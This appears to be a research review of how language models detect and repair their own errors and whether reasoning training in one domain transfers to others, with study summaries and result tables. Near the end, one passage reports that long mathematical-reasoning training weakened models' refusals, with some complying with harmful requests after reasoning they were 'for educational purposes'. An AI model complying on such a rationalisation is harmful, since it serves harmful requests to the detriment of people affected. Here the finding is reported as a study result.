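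To recover from an error, a model must notice that something is wrong, find where it went wrong, and correct it. Researchers test the first step, detection, by showing the model a solution and asking whether it contains an error. A fair test also includes correct solutions, because otherwise a model that called every solution wrong would get a perfect score.

Researchers measure how well a model locates errors by asking it for the first wrong step and comparing its answer with a reference. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) used leading models to supply the reference and found that the tested models tended to place errors too late. A model that restarts from a step after the real error keeps that error in its text. In one of the paper's set-ups, restarting from error-free text improved the accuracy of the edits by 4.4%.

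Correction is the easiest part of recovery to score when the problem has a known answer, since researchers only need to compare the new answer with the known one.

If a model had to detect a mistake before locating it, and locate it before correcting it, its repair rate would be the product of three probabilities. A model that detected 90% of its mistakes, located 80% of those and corrected 70% of those would repair about half. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that real models don't work this way. Li gave three models 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and collected each model's wrong solutions. In separate tests, each model judged those solutions, tried to correct them without help, and tried to correct them with a hint taken from its own attempt to locate the error.

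| Model | Accuracy | Wrong solutions | Detected | Corrected without help | Corrected with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected nearly three times as many wrong solutions as it detected. It presumably solved many problems again from scratch and got them right, without detecting the error in its first attempt. GPT-3.5 detected most of its errors but corrected few. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's high detection score may partly reflect a tendency to label any solution wrong.

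Li's main finding is that DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest of the three models, corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make arithmetic slips that are easy to fix. The evidence is thin. DeepSeek-Chat corrected 5 of 30 errors, and the 95% interval runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. The models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek-Chat's published shares of 44%, 33% and 22% can't come from 30 errors, though they would fit nine. Li also states that hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected three more errors with them than without.

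Even a larger study of this design couldn't show that stronger models are worse at repair, because each model tries to repair only its own mistakes. Two models might both repair 40% of easy mistakes and 10% of hard ones. If the weaker model makes 80 easy and 20 hard mistakes, it repairs 34% of them. If the stronger one makes 5 easy and 15 hard mistakes, it repairs about 18%. The stronger model's rate is lower only because it avoids most of the easy mistakes, which leaves a larger share of hard ones.

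Li's test of correction also covered only wrong solutions, so it couldn't measure how often a model would have changed a right solution to a wrong one. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured the net effect by applying self-correction methods to all answers, right and wrong. The effect varied widely by task. Averaged over the methods and models, accuracy rose by 12.7 percentage points on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 5.0 on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 1.1 on short programming tasks, and it fell by 1.4 on GSM8K. One method, used without external tools, lowered GSM8K accuracy by 18.8 points.

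The gain on GPQA may not come entirely from models correcting their errors. The models started at 18.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, so some of them may at first have failed to give a usable answer. The researchers also tested only about 100 questions per dataset, which makes a change of one or two points hard to distinguish from chance. Some of the methods let models consult a search engine, which differs from noticing a mistake unaided.

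### Planted mistakes and a model's own mistakes

Planting a mistake solves several of these problems. The experimenter knows where the mistake is and what the right step would have been, and can give every model the same mistake. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted distracting text at different points in each model's reasoning. It used 200 questions that all 15 of its models had answered correctly eight times out of eight, so a model that failed the test couldn't have failed because the question was too hard for it.

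Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used planted errors to find out whether models fail to correct mistakes because they can't or because they don't try. He put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. He defined the blind spot as

*blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)*

A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 openly available models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

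Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors but didn't start checking for them. Tsui traces this to training data. In ordinary collections of example conversations, the typical reply contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example written by a reasoning model contains dozens. Models may also stop because a reply that ends in a wrong answer still looks finished. Tsui's design can't separate the effect of whose error it is from the effect of starting a new turn.

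Results for errors that models made themselves are much less encouraging. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and not corrected, then showed each one to the same model as if the user had made it. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These mistakes were bound to be hard to catch, because the collection excluded any that a model had corrected as it went along.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on planted errors would teach models to correct their own. They used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles. They trained one version of each model only on correct solutions. For the other version, 20% of the training solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by an admission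 of the mistake and the correct step. This version was trained to predict the admission and the correction, but not the error.

The extra training raised multiplication accuracy by less than five percentage points. It raised Sudoku accuracy by about ten points for two models and not at all for the third. The researchers then cut off solutions just after the first error and let the trained models continue. The table compares planted errors with errors made by the models trained on correct solutions.

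| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Errors models had made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

The planted errors were realistic. When the researchers generated 10,000 candidate errors for the same step, the candidates included more than 95% of the errors that models had actually made. Checking was not too hard in general either, since anyone can check a Sudoku move by looking for a repeated digit. Wu and colleagues think recovery depends on the match between a particular error and its context. When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a multiplication error, it often wrote that there was a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

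That behaviour makes sense if a model checks a step by doing it again. A planted error usually replaces a step the model would have calculated correctly, so the new result disagrees with the text and reveals the mistake. When the error is the model's own, redoing the step will probably fix it if the slip was random, but if the model consistently gets that step wrong, the second attempt will give the same wrong result and appear to confirm the first.

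Wu and colleagues argue that their results help explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own mistakes, has been so effective at teaching models to correct themselves. This is plausible, but they didn't train a model with reinforcement learning for comparison, and their models were tiny by current standards.

Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, did use reinforcement learning. In their method, one model plays two roles. As the polluter, it rewrites a passage of a correct solution to mislead. As the solver, it has to reach the right answer from the corrupted text. Training rewards each role when it succeeds, and the solver also imitates repairs that the model wrote when it could see both the clean and the corrupted passage. These are the results for the largest of their four models, Qwen3-8B:

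| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solving GSM8K problems | 84.9% | 93.7% |
| Recovering from planted corruption | 14.7% | 98.7% |
| Diagnosing errors in mathematics | 18.2% | 95.1% |
| Diagnosing errors in code | 13.5% | 91.6% |
| Correcting its own wrong answers | 4.2% | 10.7% |

The model became almost perfect at repairing planted corruption but still corrected only about a tenth of its own wrong answers. However, the two tests also used different problems. Li and colleagues planted corruption only in problems the model had solved in all four attempts, while its own wrong answers came from problems it had failed, some of which were probably too hard for it. A cleaner comparison would use the occasional errors a model makes on problems it usually solves.

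### When a procedure leaves no room for repair

A model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely, an effect called self-conditioning, so hiding its past work from it might reduce errors. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that this also has a drawback. The paper tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of *n* pieces swap places in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt contained the best strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. In the most extreme procedure, a separate call to the model produced each move, given only the current position.

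This generally worked better than producing the whole solution at once. But a model that sees only the current position can't detect that an earlier move was wrong, so every mistake is permanent. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. It had a severe effect because the mistakes were unevenly distributed. Models made almost no errors on most moves, but o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, got certain moves wrong more than half the time once *n* reached 12.

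An average error rate can hide errors concentrated on a single step. Suppose a model solving a 168-move puzzle gets one move wrong 60% of the time and always gets the others right. Its average error rate is 0.36%, for which the simple horizon formula gives a 55% chance of solving the puzzle. The true chance is 40%. Asking the model for each move many times and taking the most common answer would correct random slips. But if the wrong answers to the hard move agree, they will win nearly every vote, and the model will almost never solve the puzzle.

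As a remedy, Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever repeated answers disagreed. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. They also started some predictions one move earlier and combined the votes. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the puzzle in 50 attempts.

| Procedure | n = 11 (143 moves) | n = 12 (168 moves) | n = 13 (195 moves) |
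|---|---|---|---|
| One move at a time | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One move at a time, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| Looking ahead | 100% | 56% | 76% |

Some of the improvement may come from avoiding errors rather than correcting them. GPT-5.2 also did much better with this method, partly because a prediction that started from an easy position tended to stay correct through the hard moves that followed.

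The hard moves also differed much more between models than between repeated samples from the same model. If a few moves were intrinsically difficult and models differed only in general reliability, they should have made errors on the same moves. The pattern looks more like a collection of specific weaknesses, although the comparison covers only one puzzle.

### Recovery in agents

Agents have an advantage in recovering from errors over models that reason only in text, because the software they use often returns an error message. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues suggested four main causes of longer time horizons: adapting to mistakes, reliability, reasoning and tool use. They based this on reading records of the runs, and no experiment isolated any of the four. To support it, they sorted and counted the failures in 31 failed runs from GPT-4 1106, a version from November 2023, and 32 from the later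 reasoning model o1.

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Faulty mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeated failed actions fell from 12 to 2, a drop too large to attribute easily to chance. In one recorded run, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put some code in the wrong place, made several failed attempts to move it, and finally rewrote the whole file. In a similar task, an earlier GPT-4 model introduced a stray backslash and never managed to remove it.

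The count doesn't give a recovery rate, because it includes only failures. It is also hard to attribute the difference to the models alone. The software that ran o1 had it propose six commands at each step and score them, while GPT-4 1106 proposed only one. Choosing among six should by itself reduce repetition. The o1 failures also came from harder tasks, since o1 had succeeded at more of the easy ones.

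Half of o1's failures involved giving up early, which includes submitting an answer without checking it. This is often a failure of detection, one of the three parts of repair. Kwa and colleagues observed that all the models had trouble judging their own solutions without feedback from the environment, such as the result of an automatic test.

To measure a recovery rate, researchers need to count the mistakes in successful runs as well as failed ones. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs. Most came from OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs and web browsers. Two language models marked where each error began, where the agent noticed it and where the agent had corrected it, and three researchers checked every label. Seeing the models' labels may have influenced the researchers' own.

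Agents recovered from 45.6% of errors with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60.9% with Kimi K2.5. Duan and colleagues also published the numbers of runs and errors, so readers can separate how often agents made mistakes from how often they repaired them, which they can't do from final success rates alone.

| Model | Errors per run | Share recovered | Unrepaired errors per run |
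|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Between the two Claude models, unrepaired errors fell by about two thirds. Fewer mistakes alone would have reduced them by about half, from 1.05 to 0.55 per run, and better repair accounts for the rest. Kimi K2.5 left about as many errors unrepaired as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it made fewer mistakes and repaired a slightly smaller share. These counts are per run, not per step, so longer runs would have given a model more opportunities to make errors.

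The gap between the Claude models also remains when they are compared on the same tasks. On tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%.

Agents usually recovered quickly or not at all. The median recovery on OSWorld took two steps, though the longest took 78. When an agent visibly noticed its error, it usually did so within about a step, but the time it took to correct the error varied much more. As with Claude 3 Haiku's arithmetic, agents didn't always detect an error before correcting it. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, nobody could identify a point at which the agent noticed the error.

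Unrepaired errors don't always cause a task to fail, although the formula assumes they do. Agents completed 20.6% of the tasks in which they made errors and recovered from none. They completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every labelled error, so full recovery didn't guarantee success. Part of this difference probably arises because agents recover from errors more easily on easy tasks, which they are also more likely to complete.

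### Recovery, accuracy and generality

Recovery is at least partly separate from accuracy. Before Li and colleagues trained their four models, accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 58.7% to 84.9%, while recovery from planted corruption ranged only from 12.4% to 14.7%. Recovery was tested on problems each model could solve, so the stronger models may have faced harder problems, but if the two abilities were closely linked, recovery should still have varied more. Tsui's result also supports this separation, because the word "Wait" adds no mathematical knowledge.

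Agent studies can measure recovery separately from task ability by comparing each model with itself. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduces a fault, such as a tool that stops working, and counts a recovery only if the agent leaves its environment in the same state as it did without the fault. An agent isn't penalized for failing to recover on a task it couldn't do anyway. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) freezes an agent's run at a failed point and tries each possible response several times, which shows how much of a recovery was luck.

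The separation can't be complete, though. A model that doesn't know how to do a step correctly can't repair it, however carefully it checks.

It is harder to settle whether recovery is a single general ability, but the tendency to check seems to carry across tasks. Tsui found moderate positive correlations between models' blind spots on three mathematical datasets, and a similar average blind spot, 62.8%, on logic puzzles and object tracking. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, it became far better at diagnosing errors in code. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) argues that reasoning models learn backtracking as a general strategy, since they recheck their work even when fairly confident in it.

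Success at repairing errors depends much more on the task. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. Some types of error may also be easier to fix, which would produce the same pattern without any learning. Under either explanation, a single recovery rate would describe these agents poorly.

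The models also tended to recover on different tasks. Of the tasks where at least one of the three models repaired all its errors, all three did so on 7.8% and only one did on 52.9%. If each model had independently repaired all its errors on 40% of tasks, these figures would be about 8% and 55%. On web tasks, agents recovered from 32.8% of errors, but those runs used a different model and different software, so the lower rate may not be due to the tasks.

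Some of the variation comes from the environment rather than the model. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replayed agents' runs, applied a known repair at successive points and checked whether the task could still succeed. The recoverable share ranged from 7.6% for a coding agent to 87.4% for telecom customer service. The coding figure depends heavily on how one interprets the repair, but the contrast suggests that the same ability to notice and correct mistakes would produce very different values of *r* in different environments.

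A direct test would give many models the same planted errors in many kinds of work, using only tasks that every model can do, and apply factor analysis to the recovery rates. If one factor explained most of the variation in those rates and remained after adjusting for accuracy, recovery would be a good candidate for a separate general ability. Existing studies cover too few models, or too few kinds of work, for this analysis.

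## Testing whether training in one domain improves others

Unlike leaderboard scores, a training experiment can test the causal claim, because it changes only one thing. If researchers train a model only on mathematics and its score in law then rises, the training caused the rise. Improvement on tasks unlike those a model was trained on is called transfer. We would expect a lot of transfer in the deep world and none in the strict contingent world.

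### Designing the experiment

Researchers start with a base model that has only been pretrained. They train copies, each on a single domain, and compare each copy with the original on tests from the other domains. They have to remove training questions that resemble test questions. The training must also improve performance in its own domain, because otherwise there is no gain to transfer.

Even then, the gain may come from something trivial, such as better answer formatting. A base model often keeps writing after it has answered, or puts the answer where the scoring software can't find it. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions on a law test correctly, but the software can read only half of its replies, so it scores 30%. Mathematics training that teaches it to format its answers properly could raise its law score to 60% without improving its reasoning. To rule this out, researchers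 can train another copy on the answer format alone, or on replies of the same length with no useful content.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both tested Qwen3-14B-Base, before any further training, on the same 500 mathematics problems. The model scored 60.4% in the first study and 77.8% in the second. Differences in prompts and settings apparently caused this 17-point gap, which is larger than many of the transfer effects that researchers report.

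A second check asks what the base model could already do. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 40%, the model has become much more reliable at something it could already sometimes do, which researchers call elicitation. If the base model never succeeds, however many attempts it gets, and the trained model does, the training probably taught it something new. This check doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because guessing among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts.

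Elicitation is compatible with the claim that general reliability improved. A model that makes fewer mistakes per step will more often solve problems it could previously solve only occasionally, and elicitation produces the same pattern.

### Training only on mathematics

Huan and colleagues first compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models with their base models. Most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved much in other domains. Gains transferred better in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions. But the models also differed in their data and developers, so Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment.

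They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. Another was trained to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, including the reasoning. Ren and colleagues later trained the same base model by imitation for longer, on 20,480 solutions. The table gives both studies' results, with separate baselines because the studies measured the base model differently.

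| Version of Qwen3-14B-Base | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues: untrained | 13.0% | 29.7% | 42.6% | 69.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 55.7% | 40.6% | 57.7% | 70.0% |
| Imitation of mathematics solutions | 52.0% | 21.9% | 55.9% | 42.3% |
| Ren and colleagues: untrained | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
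| Longer imitation of mathematics solutions | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

In the first study, both methods improved the model's mathematics about equally, but only reinforcement learning also improved its coding. Imitation made the model worse at coding and much worse at following instructions.

Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index, the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. The index is a poor guide to transfer in this experiment. On ACPBench, a test of planning, the base model scored 10.7% and every trained version scored between 65% and 69%, which looks more like a change in answer format than a new ability to plan. That test accounts for nearly nine tenths of the reinforcement learning model's relative gain on other reasoning tests. The highest index, 741.5, came from a version trained to imitate short solutions, which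 barely improved at mathematics and so had a tiny divisor.

The main finding holds when ACPBench is excluded. On the three remaining tests of other reasoning, reinforcement learning raised the average from 36.6% to 46.2%, while imitating full reasoning raised it to only 37.5%.

The training method may matter so much because it determines whose text the model learns from. In imitation, the model learns from another model's text and has to change its wording almost everywhere, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts and keeps most of its habits. On one word problem, Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of 15 word fragments in the model's answer, while imitation had changed 390. When they asked the imitating model for a resignation email, it filled its reply with "Wait" and "Hmm". The later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve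 General LLM Capabilities?*, from 2026, concludes that training on the model's own outputs is what matters, with or without rewards.

Ren and colleagues' results suggest that conclusion is too strong. They trained a model to imitate another model's text, and it still improved in coding, science and following instructions. When they stopped after one pass through the data, as earlier researchers had, they found the same weak transfer. With eight passes, scores on several of the other tests first fell and then rose above the base model's. During the dip, the model wrote very long answers in which it kept pursuing unproductive approaches. Much more aggressive training, with a high learning rate that never declined, eventually lowered scores in mathematics and other areas.

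Researchers can miss transfer if they stop an experiment early. Transfer also depends on the quality of the solutions in the training data. When Ren and colleagues used NuminaMath, a dataset with lower-quality solutions, the coding score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%, and even mathematics got slightly worse.

A net score also combines new abilities with lost ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) separates them by checking which questions each model got right before and after training, in nearly 30 pairs of models. It also subtracts the changes expected from guessing. Suppose a model scores 60% on a four-option test both before and after training, but 15% of its answers change from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. By the paper's formula, guessing explains about 5 points of each change, so the model has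 really lost about 10% of the questions and gained another 10%.

Training base models on written reasoning produced large gains in mathematics and logic. Losses were generally small, except on questions about culture and factual knowledge. Reinforcement learning and imitation gave similar results, which is further reason to doubt that the training method alone determines how well a model transfers. Harmon and colleagues caution that many gains reflect better elicitation of existing abilities, and that an answer that seems lost may still be in the model.

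They also looked at models whose developers had continued pretraining on large amounts of code or mathematics. These specialised models rarely improved on other subjects. Some became harder to test. For example, a coding model might answer a question about American presidents and then add a program. Training on more text from one domain evidently isn't enough to improve performance in others, even when that domain is mathematics.

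### Which domains help one another

Most of these studies train models only on mathematics. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covered more domains. It used 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and knowledge-based subjects such as medicine, law and finance to test 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains a model was trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other domains.

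The results varied widely around those averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own domain, so they provide little evidence about transfer. The ten that improved in their own domain gained an average of 9.9 points there and lost an average of 1.7 elsewhere, although four of them also improved elsewhere. Results differed even between two sizes of the same coding model trained by the same method. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 30 points in code and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 in both.

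Some of these swings probably come from answer formats. Hu and colleagues report that a finance model's score on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. The possible answers are yes, no and maybe, so random guessing would score about 33%. A model that scores 3% is mostly failing to give an answer the software can read, so a further drop isn't evidence about its medical reasoning.

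Their own training experiment is cleaner. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one domain. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics but lost 1.8 on everything else combined, because a drop in the knowledge subjects outweighed its improvement in code. The code copy also got worse at the knowledge subjects. The knowledge copy, oddly, improved in mathematics and got worse in its own domain.

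Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning about law or medicine includes the elements of mathematical reasoning, along with others. That would explain why knowledge training helped with mathematics, but not why it failed to help with knowledge. A general change, such as better use of the available length, seems at least as likely an explanation.

They conclude that transfer stays weak across different set-ups, but one of their results is more favourable to transfer. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics instead, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, both statistically significant. The gap between the two gains was about the same as before, but this time the model improved outside its training domain.

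Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest controlled comparison in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built a dataset called GURU with six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 examples from each domain, and another copy on all six domains together.

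Training a model in mathematics, code or science improved its performance in all three. Performance on logic, simulation and table tasks improved little unless the model trained on them directly. Training in other domains raised scores most on easier tests and much less on competition mathematics and hard programming problems. *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), MBZUAI's own account of the study, describes reasoning as a collection of domain-specific skills.

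The data only partly support that description. Three of the six domains did help one another, and the tests could have missed small gains in the others. Each test had at most 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points. However, Cheng and colleagues did take steps to limit the effects of format. They trained each model until its scores stopped rising, and by then it should have learned to follow the instructions. They also saw the same pattern in the larger model, which follows instructions better from the start.

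They also trained full models on all of GURU and compared them with other researchers' models that had started from the same base and concentrated on mathematics. These are the results at 32 billion parameters:

| Test | GURU (six domains) | Open-Reasoner-Zero (mathematics) | SimpleRL (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 34.9% | 47.5% | 27.2% |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 50.6% | 55.7% | 46.5% |
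| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.3% | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| Questions about tables (HiTab) | 82.0% | 63.3% | 69.0% |
| Logic grids (Zebra Puzzle) | 45.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Open-Reasoner-Zero did better than GURU in both mathematics and science, which fits the cluster that Cheng and colleagues found. The gap on Zebra Puzzle, where the solver has to work out facts such as who lives in which house, is by far the largest. It may exaggerate the difference in reasoning, because the two mathematics models probably often failed to produce a complete, readable grid. The test gives partial credit, so even a grid filled in at random should earn more than 1%.

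Still, GURU training seems to have done more than fix the format. On Zebra Puzzle, GURU models kept their advantage over their base models even when both had many attempts, which suggests they had learned something new. In competition mathematics, however, the smaller base model caught up with its GURU version at 64 attempts. Cheng and colleagues warn that such comparisons depend on how much randomness is allowed in the answers.

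The difficulty of the training problems within a domain also affects performance in other domains. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard ones. The hard problems raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the copy trained on them scored only 73.1% on HumanEval, a test of writing short, easy programs, compared with 82.3% for the other copy.

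### How the results fit together

Cheng and colleagues attribute the mathematics, code and science cluster to pretraining. Qwen2.5's pretraining data included a great deal of all three, so training in one may bring out knowledge the model already has in the others. They cite research in which even random or incorrect rewards improved Qwen's mathematics. If almost any training raises a mathematics score, a rise after training on code may not come from anything the model learned from code. A useful control would be to train another copy of the model on the same code problems with random rewards.

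The pretraining explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by varying the pretraining data. Hu and colleagues prefer the explanation that skills transfer between domains with similar patterns of reasoning. Mathematics and code both proceed by exact steps, while a legal question may require interpreting a vague clause. The two explanations are hard to separate because mathematics and code are also common in pretraining data. Logic puzzles are as exact as mathematics but, according to Cheng and colleagues, rarer in pretraining data. Performance on them improved little after mathematics training, which slightly favours the pretraining explanation.

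The choice of tests accounts for another apparent conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that mathematics training helps with science, while Hu and colleagues found that it doesn't help with knowledge subjects. Cheng and colleagues tested science with GPQA Diamond, which contains many physics and chemistry questions that require several steps of deduction. Much of the medical and legal material that Hu and colleagues used depends more on knowing or interpreting the relevant facts. Both studies also tested models on tables, and they broadly agree that mathematics training does little there.

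The model's starting point may matter most. Huan and colleagues and Ren and colleagues began with base models that had never practised reasoning at length, and the models' mathematics scores rose sharply. Hu and colleagues' main experiment began with a model that had already learned to imitate the long reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its mathematics score rose by only about three points. Both sets of results would make sense if the first round of reasoning training teaches habits that are useful everywhere and later rounds mostly add domain-specific skills. This explanation also fits Harmon and colleagues' data, in which reasoning training produced large gains from base models but small ones when developers applied a little of it to models that already followed instructions.

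This best fits the account in which tasks share some components but not all. It would also mean that large transfer in a base model is a poor predictor of what happens when a developer gives more mathematics training to a model that already reasons well.

### Whether checking and backtracking are what transfers

Checking one's work is an obvious candidate for a habit learned in mathematics that could also help with code and science. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) added such habits to models and took them away. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

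Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which each have 3 billion parameters, began with similarly low scores. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Even before the training, Qwen often checked its results and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either.

Gandhi and colleagues then gave Llama a small set of worked examples before its reinforcement learning. Examples that included backtracking raised its final performance to Qwen's level or above. To test whether longer answers alone were enough, they gave other copies examples with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length. Those copies reached only 30% to 35%. The empty examples also lowered Qwen's performance, because it stopped using the behaviours it had shown before.

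Examples that ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, provided they showed the same behaviours. Llama had to learn how to search from the examples, and reinforcement learning could then improve its accuracy. During reinforcement learning, Llama checked its work and backtracked more often, but set subgoals and worked backwards from the target less often, although the examples had included all four behaviours.

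This is good evidence that checking and backtracking help a small model learn Countdown. It is weaker evidence about transfer, because most of the examples and all the final tests were Countdown puzzles. Gandhi and colleagues tested transfer more directly in another experiment. They took mathematical web pages that contained these behaviours and others that contained almost none, and had a larger model rewrite both sets in the same format. Llama then continued pretraining on one set or the other before learning Countdown. Only the copy trained on the pages with checking and backtracking caught up with Qwen. Training on examples of these behaviours in general mathematics helped with a particular game, although the two sets of pages may also have differed in other ways.

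Ren and colleagues ran the experiment in the opposite direction. They trained base models on long Countdown solutions and tested them on other subjects.

| Test of Qwen3-14B | Untrained | Countdown with long reasoning | Varied mathematics without long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.7% | 41.7% | 17.0% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 43.8% | 40.3% |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.1% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
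| Broad knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 61.8% | 65.4% | 69.1% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 61.3% | 71.7% |

Training on an arithmetic game improved chemistry and programming scores, even though the game teaches neither subject. It also improved competition mathematics scores more than training on varied mathematics problems whose solutions left out the long reasoning. This result is hard to explain under the strict contingent account. But the pattern reversed on MMLU-Pro and IFEval, so training on long reasoning isn't better for every task.

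Besides checking, the long solutions break problems into parts, try different methods and give the model more room to work. Gandhi and colleagues controlled for length but tested only Countdown, while Ren and colleagues tested many subjects but compared long reasoning with none. A decisive experiment would remove only the checking and backtracking from the long Countdown solutions, keep the length the same and see whether the gains in coding and science disappear.

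Two findings give some support to the idea that checking is a general habit. Li and colleagues found that practice at repairing mathematics carried over to code, and Ren and colleagues found that as their models recovered from the early dip, their correct answers in coding and science contained more checking. But a habit can spread without improving performance. Ren and colleagues also found that weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning and gained little from it.

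Training on long mathematical reasoning also weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests, much more than training on the same solutions without the reasoning did. Some models complied after reasoning that a request was "for educational purposes". The training evidently changed behavior far outside mathematics, but the change wasn't simply a gain in general competence.

### Whether larger models transfer more

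The largest models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters, and several of the most informative have 3 billion or fewer. The effect of size within this range is unclear. Ren and colleagues found that Countdown training raised GPQA Diamond by 8.9 points in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 but only 1.9 points in the 8-billion version. In a further 2026 test, mathematics training also transferred substantially in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, though its scores fluctuated during training. Cheng and colleagues saw much the same transfer at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that larger versions of published models gained more in the domains they were trained on, but not correspondingly more in other domains.

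These findings are compatible if larger models learn more from any training but most of the extra learning is specific to the domain they were trained on. They could also reflect differences in the data and methods used to train the published models. Either way, extending a trend from 32 billion parameters to the leading commercial models would be risky, because those models have had far more training of every kind.

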